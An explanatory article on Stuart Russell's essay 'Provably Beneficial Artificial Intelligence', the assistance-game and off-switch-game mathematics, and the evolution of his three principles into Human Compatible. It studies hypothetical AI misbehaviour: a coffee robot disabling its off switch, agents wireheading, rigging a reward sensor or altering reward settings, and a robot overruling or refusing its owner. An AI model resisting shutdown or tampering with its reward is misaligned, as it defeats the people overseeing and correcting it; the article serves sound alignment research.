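# Stuart Russell's essay "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" and its path to Human Compatible

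## What the essay argues and where it came from, up to 2017

"Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is a 2017 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It is about how people could stay safe if machines come to make better decisions than they do. Russell argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine should pursue whatever people value, start out uncertain about what that is, and learn about it from people's choices.

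The essay is a chapter of *The Next Step: Exponential Life*, a book by twenty authors on fast-developing technologies. The Spanish bank BBVA publishes a book of this kind every year through OpenMind, its free online platform. BBVA called this one the ninth in *Francisco González*, its report of the launch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The other contributors include the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the astronomer Martin Rees, according to the distributor's list in Artbook's *The Next Step*. OpenMind was presenting the book by 8 February 2017, when Dory Gascueña summarized each chapter in a few lines in OpenMind's *Essential* (2017). Gascueña summarized Russell's as "Yes to artificial intelligence, but only if it is to our advantage."

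This indirect account of the essay draws on Russell's other articles and talks and on what other people wrote about the essay. The order of topics follows two slide decks from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, a 2024 course deck and an undated deck by Zhang, Lee and colleagues, both titled *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

Russell had by then been making the case in public for about two years. He was already proposing "provably beneficial" AI in the slides of his lecture *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, and Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported a Cambridge lecture of that title. He sketched the same programme in a short essay for the website Edge. On 27 May 2016 he opened a colloquium at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in Berkeley. In his abstract, in MIRI's *Colloquium Series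 on Robust and Beneficial AI*, he said he would answer those who disputed the need to reorient the field. In June, Scientific American published his article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, which set out three principles for designing safe machines. In August the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre under Russell, according to a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016).

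### Getting what one asks for

The argument starts from what AI researchers mean by intelligence. An older idea was the imitation of human behaviour and logical reasoning. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the field had spent about twenty years on intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in an environment, and that it judged them by how good their decisions were. The underlying definition, which Russell (2019) gave in a later set of slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, measures people's intelligence by how well their actions are likely to serve their own goals. Researchers applied this definition to machines, but a machine has no objectives until somebody supplies them.

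Engineers usually supply a machine's objectives as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The machine then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Russell later called this approach, in which people fix the objective and the machine optimises it, the standard model. In the Edge essay he complained that AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, leave the function for someone else to specify. They can therefore improve the optimising without limit and still get terrible results, because "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". For example, a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips might invent astonishing technology while turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips.

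Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had seen the difficulty much earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people who start a machine they cannot later interfere with should first check that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Russell repeatedly quotes this sentence, usually without its middle, where Wiener explained that the machine's action would be so fast and irrevocable that people would lack the facts to step in before it was over. One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

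Wiener illustrated the point with the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie and the monkey's paw. Russell's favourite example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too. The value alignment problem is the task of making a machine's objective match what people actually want. In his long-term future slides, Russell gives a reason to doubt that a nearly right objective would produce nearly right results. If an objective leaves out something people care about, the best plan by that objective often pushes the missing thing to an extreme, because the machine would sacrifice any amount of it for even a tiny gain on the stated goal.

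A second danger is that a machine may resist being switched off. Russell's example is a robot whose sole objective is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it would have a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Removing anyone who could get in the way might also raise its chance of success, and more resources help with almost any objective. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that capable machines would pursue such intermediate goals whatever their final ones. In 1951 Alan Turing had imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that plan could fail if a machine disables its off switch first.

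The conclusion holds only if the robot can foresee being switched off, has some means of preventing it, and has nothing in its objective that counts against doing so. A real coffee machine does not meet these conditions. Russell worries about machines that are capable enough to meet the first two, and whose designers forgot to give them an objective that counts against preventing the switch-off.

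### The usual reasons for not worrying

Russell next addresses the objections. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of such arguments, Yampolskiy credits the essay with a list that also includes quick fixes, such as keeping the machine in a box or merging with it. Russell's replies are short and vary in quality.

Russell answers those who say that superhuman AI will never happen, or that it is too soon to worry, with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that superhuman AI is near. Russell did not think it was near, and in the Scientific American article he expected "probably decades" in which to plan. In their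 paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark make a sounder argument by comparing early safety research to home insurance. People insure a house without believing that it will burn down, because a non-negligible risk is enough to justify a modest expense.

That leaves open whether research on machines nobody has yet designed is worth even modest spending. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, slides for a January talk that covered much the same topics as the essay, Russell (2017) asks exactly when people should start to worry about an asteroid due in 2066. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, since astronomers can calculate an orbit and know what a deflection would have to achieve. He makes a better comparison in answering sceptics who had likened concern about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. AI research, he said, is more like spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with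 no plan for what to breathe.

Russell answers the objection "We can just switch it off" sarcastically, saying that a superintelligent machine would surely never think of that. His serious answer is the coffee robot argument, which applies to machines with fixed objectives. His own proposal still relies on an off switch, but he tries to change the machine's objective so that it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

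Another suggestion is that people and machines will simply work in teams. Russell replies that teammates need a common goal, so anyone who proposes a team is assuming that the alignment problem has already been solved. His reply is right, but it does not address a milder version of the idea, in which a machine works with people to learn what they want. That version is close to what Russell himself recommends.

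Russell was less patient with the complaint that people who talk about AI's risks ignore its benefits. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and Allan Dafoe called this nonsense and compared it to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

### The three principles

Russell's remedy is a set of three principles, which he published in the Scientific American article in June 2016. The 2024 course deck attributes nearly identical wording to the essay.

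The first is that "the machine's purpose must be to maximize the realization of human values", and Russell adds that the machine should have "no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself". This rules out machines that choose their own goals, which some people had suggested as a way around the problem. It also rules out survival as an end in itself, though a machine may still protect itself where that serves people. The machine should not adopt human tastes either. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn to have coffee ready, but should not come to want coffee for itself.

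The unusual principle is the second one, that the machine "must be initially uncertain about what those human values are." This rules out the standard model, in which an engineer writes down a final objective for the machine to optimise. Russell says that this "sidesteps Wiener's problem", since nobody has to be sure of having put the right purpose in. The machine can learn more as it goes along, but "may never achieve complete certainty". A person reaches for the off switch when the robot is about to do something the person does not want. A robot that aims at human values, and may be wrong about them, does better if it lets the person switch it off, because it can learn from that decision, whereas a robot that is certain of its objective would learn nothing from it.

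The third principle is that the machine must be able to find out what people value by "observing the choices that we humans make". Designers therefore do not program a list of values, and the machine does not work out morality from first principles. Without this principle, the uncertainty in the second would do little good, because a machine that never learned about human values could not become useful.

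"Values" is a loose word here, and Russell came to prefer "preferences", by which he means everything a person cares about in how the future goes, including petty things. Read this way, the principles require a machine to help people get what they want, not to hold admirable moral opinions, which is why bad or muddled wants cause trouble later on.

### What "provably" means

The essay's technical part starts with inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The essay then moves on to a cooperative version, a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. Russell and his colleagues used a small model of the off switch to prove that, under stated assumptions, such a robot gains by letting a person switch it off.

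That result is a first example of what Russell wants to do on a larger scale. In the January 2017 slides, he describes a plan in which researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. They then bring the assumptions closer to reality step by step. Assuming a perfect solver is a sensible precaution, because a guarantee that held only while the machine was bad at its job would fail once the machine became capable, which is when people would need it.

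Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had already described the limits of such a proof. A theorem about a machine has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The machine can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ fails to capture what people wanted. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible meets the requirement perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. They wrote that no proof can show that ψ captures what people wanted, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition against which to check it. Under Russell's principles, engineers no longer have to write down the right objective, but they do have to specify correctly how human behaviour relates to human values.

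### Reasons for hope, and three obstacles

Russell thought the problem was hard but soluble. Machines can learn from a vast record, mostly in writing and film, of what people do and how others react. There is also a financial incentive to solve the problem long before superintelligence. If one badly designed domestic robot cooks the family cat because it doesn't understand the difference between sentimental and nutritional value, nobody will buy domestic robots. In the Edge essay, he added that a cautious machine with very broad initial beliefs about human values would consult people at length before doing anything serious.

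The market argument is convincing for mistakes like the cat, which are early, visible and bad for sales. It is less convincing for a fault that shows only once a machine is powerful enough to do irreversible damage. Russell partly conceded this in the same essay, writing that nobody yet understood the extent to which greater capability might magnify small errors in alignment.

The obstacles he lists all concern the third principle. People are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and they have limited powers of calculation, so their actions do not always reflect their values. A machine that assumed people always choose what is best for them would conclude that a smoker who keeps trying to give up values cigarettes above health. A machine that allowed for mistakes would have to decide whether the mistake is smoking or trying to quit, and it could not tell from a record of cigarettes smoked.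 Inferring values from behaviour requires a theory of how people turn values into behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, the machine will reach wrong conclusions however much it observes.

People also want different things. Even if a machine knew exactly what each member of a family wanted for the holidays, it would still need a way to weigh one person's wishes against another's, and more observation would not provide one. Russell wrote only that robots "must be sensitive to potential conflicts and trade-offs among people", without proposing a rule for resolving them.

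Russell also says that machines should neither help nor emulate people who are "just plain evil". The first principle prevents emulation, since the machine adopts nobody's desires as its own. Refusing to help is harder. If a machine correctly learns that its owner enjoys tormenting a neighbour, the owner's values are still human values. The neighbour's wish to be left alone counts too, but whether it outweighs the owner's pleasure depends on the still-missing rule for weighing people's values, and on whether pleasure in cruelty should count at all. Observing the owner more closely will not settle either question.

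Russell ends by asking AI researchers to redefine their field so that its goal is systems that are provably beneficial to people, rather than pure intelligence. He sees this as part of AI research, not as ethics added from outside, just as fusion researchers regard containment as part of fusion research. In his January 2017 slides, he remarks that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and not "I design bridges that don't fall down".

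## The mathematics behind the principles

Russell's three principles become a mathematical problem once somebody specifies what the robot knows, what it can do, and how a person's choices depend on what the person wants. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues did most of this work in 2016, building on an idea he proposed in the 1990s.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) offered three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Learning a reward function is more useful than copying the behaviour when circumstances change. If a road closes, a robot that has copied a driver's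 route is stuck, while one that has learned that the driver likes short, quiet routes can find another.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero to everything, for example, fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. From the functions that fit, Ng and Russell chose one that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is convenient, but the function it selects may not match what people actually want. Later researchers kept all the candidates, gave each a probability, and updated the probabilities after each observed choice. A robot that works this way has the uncertainty described in Russell's second principle, and a way to reduce it.

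*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, identifies two flaws in using IRL to solve the value alignment problem by having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. The first is that the robot would come to seek coffee for itself. This flaw disappears once the robot's objective is the human's reward, as Russell's first principle requires.

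The second flaw is harder to fix. Standard IRL assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach. It doesn't allow for the person giving lessons or the robot asking questions and experimenting. Someone who wants a robot to take over making coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. The robot should ask about the button with the steam symbol and try making a few cups, even if they turn out badly.

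### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore replaced the watching robot with a game for two players, a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and the usual name is now an assistance game. It has the following parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
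- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each θ in Θ stands for one thing the human might want;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At every step the players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

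The human teaches and the robot learns, although these rules don't require either, because they share a payoff and only the human knows what it depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for an employee who has their own wishes. A robot in an assistance game has no such wishes, so conflict can arise only from its ignorance of θ. This assumes that engineers can build a robot that pursues the objective they write down.

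A small example in the paper shows why it is useful for a human to teach a robot. The two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. All values of θ are equally likely at the start.

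Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on 0.25, the average of the values still possible, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

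Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), counting the robot's 90, while making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that in some assistance games, the human's best response to a robot running IRL is to violate IRL's assumption that she acts as an expert. In this game, teaching adds only about 0.27 to a total of 69, averaged over all values of θ.

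The researchers found a clearer advantage in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, then the robot restarts from a random square and collects what reward it can alone. The reward at each square depends on its distance from certain landmarks. The robot knows where the landmarks are but not how much the human likes or dislikes each one. The researchers compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations on 500 random sets of reward parameters, in versions with 3 and 10 landmarks.

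In the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The teacher visits both good areas. Teaching did better on all three measures: the reward the robot missed by not knowing the true parameters, the error in its estimate of them, and the difference between the behaviour that the true and estimated parameters would produce. This was true even though the robot still interpreted each demonstration as an expert's. But the teacher was a program designed to take into account how the robot would interpret its moves. The researchers expect experienced users to teach in a similar way, but did not test any.

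The experiments also varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfection also does badly, because many reward functions share the same optimal path and the human cannot signal which one is hers. The robot did best when it assumed that the human was fairly good but made mistakes.

Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation even in small games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the problem reduces to planning for a single decision-maker, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its current beliefs about θ. But the planner must consider every rule that assigns the human an action for each possible θ, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative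 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which θ is the recipe and each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes there are 16 such rules, and with ten there would be over a million.

Malik and colleagues avoided the search by noting that the human knows everything relevant, so the planner can compute her best response to each of the robot's plans. This made finding exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster. Their method also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided the planner is given the relationship between how good each action is and how likely she is to choose it. In the larger games they could now solve, the human again chose actions that were worse in themselves but gave the robot more information.

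Russell's desired theorem, that people are better off with the robot than without it, follows almost immediately inside an assistance game. If the robot has the option of doing nothing, the best pair of policies must have an expected reward at least as high as the human's best policy paired with an idle robot, because that pair is one of the options. The difficulty lies in the assumptions that the human's preferences stay fixed and are among the possibilities in Θ, that the robot's starting probabilities are right, and that both players follow the computed policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last assumption "clearly infeasible in reality", since nobody can program the human.

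### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell wrote with the same co-authors, uses a very small assistance game to examine how uncertainty changes the coffee robot's reason to disable its off switch. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, which may be negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

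| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and let E stand for the average over the robot's beliefs. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U], because the robot receives U when the human allows the action and nothing otherwise. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

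Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore avoids all the bad outcomes of acting at once and keeps all the good ones that switching off would lose. Δ is the smaller of waiting's advantages over these two alternatives, and neither advantage can be negative. The main theorem is that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

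In an example with numbers that are not from the paper, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a rational human, only the good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth 8 on average and Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. The robot gains by asking even though the action is probably good. If the delay caused the human a loss greater than Δ, such as 5, the robot would act at once.

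Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the human's decision, from which the robot learns whether U is positive. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, the robot would learn nothing from it, and waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is certain of U also has nothing to learn. It is indifferent between waiting and doing what it already thinks best if the human is perfectly rational, and it prefers not to wait if it expects the human to make any mistakes.

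The result therefore depends on the human's judgement as much as on the robot's uncertainty. Suppose the human in the illustration chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. Once e exceeds one third, this falls below 4, the value of acting at once, and the robot stops deferring.

A flat error rate is unrealistic, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. The paper uses a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability

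π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. In the illustration, a β of 10 means that the human wrongly blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the much worse one only 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still waits. At a β of 20 it is worth about 3.9, and the robot acts.

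Sometimes a robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The model gives the right answer here, but by the same reasoning a robot would overrule an adult it considered as unreliable as a toddler. Whether it defers to the right people depends on how accurately it judges them.

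For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a formula that separates the two influences:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it becomes slightly better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decision depends on how good the action is. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

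Under the formula, a robot made as unsure as possible would always wait, but it would have no idea what people want and so could not pick out anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and that exaggerating its uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. This is awkward for Russell's programme because the machines that worry him most have the most options.

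The theorem covers a single decision in which asking carries no penalty, the human knows what the action is worth, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information. Rohin Shah, in a summary for his *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that the game ends as soon as the human decides. In a longer game, a robot might do better to disable its switch, do nothing harmful, and watch the human until it understood why she had wanted it off. Shah did not think this would be a catastrophe, since the robot would be idle in the meantime. But the robot would still have disabled its off switch, which the theorem was meant to rule out. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that other sources of information could create an incentive to disable the switch, and leaves longer games and errors in the robot's model to later work.

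### Rewards as evidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives reward as a signal, such as a number from a program or a person's press of a button, and tries to maximize the total. A sufficiently capable machine could do this by taking over the button, which researchers call wireheading. In his January 2017 slides, Russell argues that the fault is in the mathematics, because "reward signals are not actual rewards". A press of the button is a human action that provides information about the true reward, just as pressing an off switch does. A robot that takes over the button loses this information and gains nothing, because its own presses provide no information about what the human wants.

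This is correct but incomplete, because the robot also has to recognise that presses it causes itself are not evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the problem with a chess-playing agent that uses its reward signal to learn which outcomes its owner values. The agent assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 to the owner and a one-third probability to its being worth +1. The expected value of losing is therefore −1/3, so the agent should avoid it. But suppose that it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report +1. If it treats that report as evidence of what its owner values, it concludes that its owner must enjoy its losing and counts the result as a success.

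Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent, despite treating the signal as evidence, ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does. They therefore restrict the agent to actions after which the reward it predicts matches what its beliefs about the owner imply. Rigging the sensor fails this test, because the agent would predict a report of +1 with certainty while its beliefs give +1 only a one-third chance. They proved that the restricted agent values each action by its effects on the world, according to its current beliefs, and gains nothing by tampering. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor reports accurately. How to build an agent that reliably meets that condition remained an open question.

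*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later applied the question to assistance games. It classed them as direct learning, in which the agent pursues the reward the user intends and treats whatever the user says or does as data about it. The paper compared agents in a grid world where the user wants diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. An ordinary agent that plans optimally changes its reward settings so that both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user first, learns that the user wants diamonds, and collects those.

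Everitt and colleagues showed that a direct learner's only possible motive for influencing the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. They assumed that the data affects the world only through the agent's actions, that the intended reward does not depend on the data, and that the data reveals nothing about how the world works. Even under these assumptions, the motive can still be harmful, because an agent could get more informative answers by forcibly interrogating the user.

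The argument also depends on the rule the robot uses to interpret the data, which specifies how likely a person with given wants is to behave in a given way. The designer has to supply this rule because the robot never observes the true reward and so cannot check the rule against experience. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual choice, the noisily rational rule, describes someone pursuing their own aims, and that data the robot has tampered with may not follow it.

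## How the principles became those of Human Compatible, 2017 to 2019

Russell kept rewording his three principles after the 2016 Scientific American article. In his January 2017 slides, he called them "three simple ideas". That April, in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he named the first two altruism and humility. He changed the wording again in his February 2019 slides. The final version is in his book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, which Viking published on 8 October 2019. He repeated the book's wording in a 2022 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

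| Subject | January 2017 slides | TED talk, April 2017 | February 2019 slides | Book, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The robot's only objective is to maximize the realization of human values | "to maximize the realization of human objectives, of human values" | The robot's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences | The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences |
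| Uncertainty | The robot is initially uncertain about what those values are | "the robot does not know what those human values are" | The robot is initially uncertain about what those preferences are | The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are |
| Evidence | The best source of information about human values is human behavior | "primarily by observation of human choices" | The source of information about human preferences is human behavior | The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior |

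### From "values" to "preferences"

The word "values" makes people think of morality, so in his 2017 TED talk Russell had to explain that he did not mean "touchy-feely, goody-goody values", only whatever a person would prefer their life to be like. He was already talking about preferences, and adopting that word did not change the aim.

Russell gave another reason in a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*. The phrase "value alignment" suggests building a machine with the same values as a person. He thinks this is impossible, partly because people do not fully know their own preferences. For example, he had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he could not tell a machine whether he would like it.

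Russell (2022) gives the most exact definition of preferences in *If We Succeed*, where they are "among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. For example, someone might prefer a dull but safe future to an even chance of a wonderful or a terrible one.

People's preferences cover the whole future, including what sort of people they become. Russell used this point in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, to answer the worry that helpful machines would make people dependent. He said that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, found the image patronizing, and Russell agreed that parent and child is the wrong model, since people ought to be in charge. But a machine that refuses a request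 for the sake of a long-run preference has to judge which matters more to the person, and the request itself is evidence against refusing.

When Russell changed "robot" to "machine", he returned to the word he had used in 2016. "Machine" suits the book better because one of its first examples is software. Social media companies program algorithms to maximize clicks, and Russell argues that the algorithms do this by pushing users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably. In the book he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but in the 2022 essay he writes more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

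### From "best source" to "ultimate source"

The principle about evidence changed the most. Russell first called human behaviour the "best" source of information, which implies that there are others, and later the "ultimate" source, which implies that all the information comes from behaviour in the end. He could make the stronger claim because he defines behaviour broadly. He told the Future of Life Institute that it means everything people do and have done, including every book, film and broadcast, and even an annoyed silence after a question. In 2022 he added inaction, permissions, artefacts and social structures.

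With human behaviour defined this broadly, the principle is hard to dispute, and it excludes less than one might think. An engineer typing an objective into a machine also counts as human behaviour, so the machine can use the objective, but only as evidence of what the engineer wants.

Russell treats requests the same way. In the February 2019 slides, he explains that when a person asks for coffee, the robot learns that coffee is worth more to them than it would otherwise have expected. The robot may know very little about the person's other preferences, but this does no harm as long as it leaves everything else alone. That is usually safe, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. For the same reason, the robot can learn about their preferences from the state of the world.

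The meaning of a request also depends on its context. If the only petrol station for 250 miles has run out of coffee, Russell said on the podcast, the robot should offer tea or a Coke instead of crossing the desert. He also described a program by his colleague Bob Wilensky that helped people manage their computer files. If someone asked it for more disk space, it had to infer that they did not want all their files deleted.

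The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, raised the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that nobody can infer a person's preferences from behaviour without first assuming something about how rational that person is. Russell agreed that this is logically true, since the chess champion Garry Kasparov might have wanted to lose every game and been so bad at losing that he kept playing winning moves. But Russell thought such explanations make the word "preference" meaningless. If someone always takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be silly to say that they want the coal. Russell therefore assumes that when a choice is obvious, people generally make it.

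This assumption is reasonable, but the designer has to supply it, and it helps least with difficult choices, such as a career or a medical treatment, where people would most want a machine's help.

### Two remarks from 2016

The later principles leave out two things Russell had said in 2016. One was that the machine should have no innate desire to protect itself. He still mentioned this in the TED talk, contrasting it with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must protect its own existence. In 2020 he told 80,000 Hours that no separate rule is needed, because the first principle already gives a machine a reason to keep itself working when that helps people.

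The other remark was that the machine may never become completely certain, a question that the phrase "initially uncertain" leaves open. After the TED talk, the host Chris Anderson asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that he wanted the robot to learn, and that "it'll only become more certain as it becomes more correct".

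That is true only if the robot interprets the evidence correctly. Russell said that engineers would design it to do so, and that it would understand, for example, that books are biased because they mostly describe kings, princes and elite white men. A robot that took books as a fair sample of humanity could become very confident but wrong, and would then have less reason to let people switch it off.

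### What the book adds

In the book, Russell explains that the principles are meant to guide developers, not to be programmed into machines as laws. This is another difference from Asimov, whose robots have their laws built in. At TED, Anderson had already suggested a built-in rule that robots comply whenever anyone tries to switch them off. Russell called this a terrible idea, again using the example of a young child in a self-driving car.

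In the book, Russell also fills the gap about certainty by saying that a machine should give every logically possible preference some probability, however small. A machine learns by multiplying the probability of each preference by how well that preference explains what the machine sees, so a preference that starts with zero probability will stay at zero.

To take an example that is not from the book, suppose a robot thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its owner prefers tea to coffee, and expects her to choose her preferred drink nine times out of ten. Each time she chooses tea, the odds that she prefers it become nine times higher, and after four such choices the probability is about 87 per cent. If the robot had started with a probability of zero, it would stay at zero however often she chose tea. Because the robot allows for her mistakes, no finite number of choices can make it completely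 certain either, as Russell had said in 2016. However, the rule is hard to follow because a program can assign probabilities only to preferences that it can represent.

The principles refer to "human preferences" without specifying whose. At TED, Russell joked about a digital assistant that delays the secretary-general's plane so that its owner can get to his anniversary dinner. He also imagined a robot that refuses to cook for its hungry owner and leaves to help people in South Sudan, who need it more. In the book he calls the second case the Somalia problem. In a summary of the book, 80,000 Hours asked why anyone would buy such a machine. Customers may pay more for a machine that puts them first, which weakens Russell's hope that the market will reward good design.

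The February 2019 slides mention a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about policies that cannot be changed to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. If everyone has the same beliefs about the future, such a policy maximizes a weighted sum of people's preferences. The theorem does not determine the weights. Russell and two colleagues, Critch and Desai, extended it to people who disagree about the future and found that the weights shift towards those whose predictions come true.

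In the same slides, Russell proposes giving no weight to sadism, pride and envy. This would deal with the owner who enjoys tormenting a neighbour, but a sadist's preferences are human preferences too, so excluding them departs from the stated aim and requires a moral judgement by the designer.

### The principles after 2019

Russell made no further changes to the principles in the next few years. He reused the 2017 essay's title for his Turing Lecture on 26 May 2020, according to a notice from CHAI, his Berkeley centre (*Stuart Russell’s Recent Media Appearances*, 2020). He rewrote the opening chapters of his textbook to say that the standard model is wrong, but admitted to 80,000 Hours that all the technical material still relied on that model.

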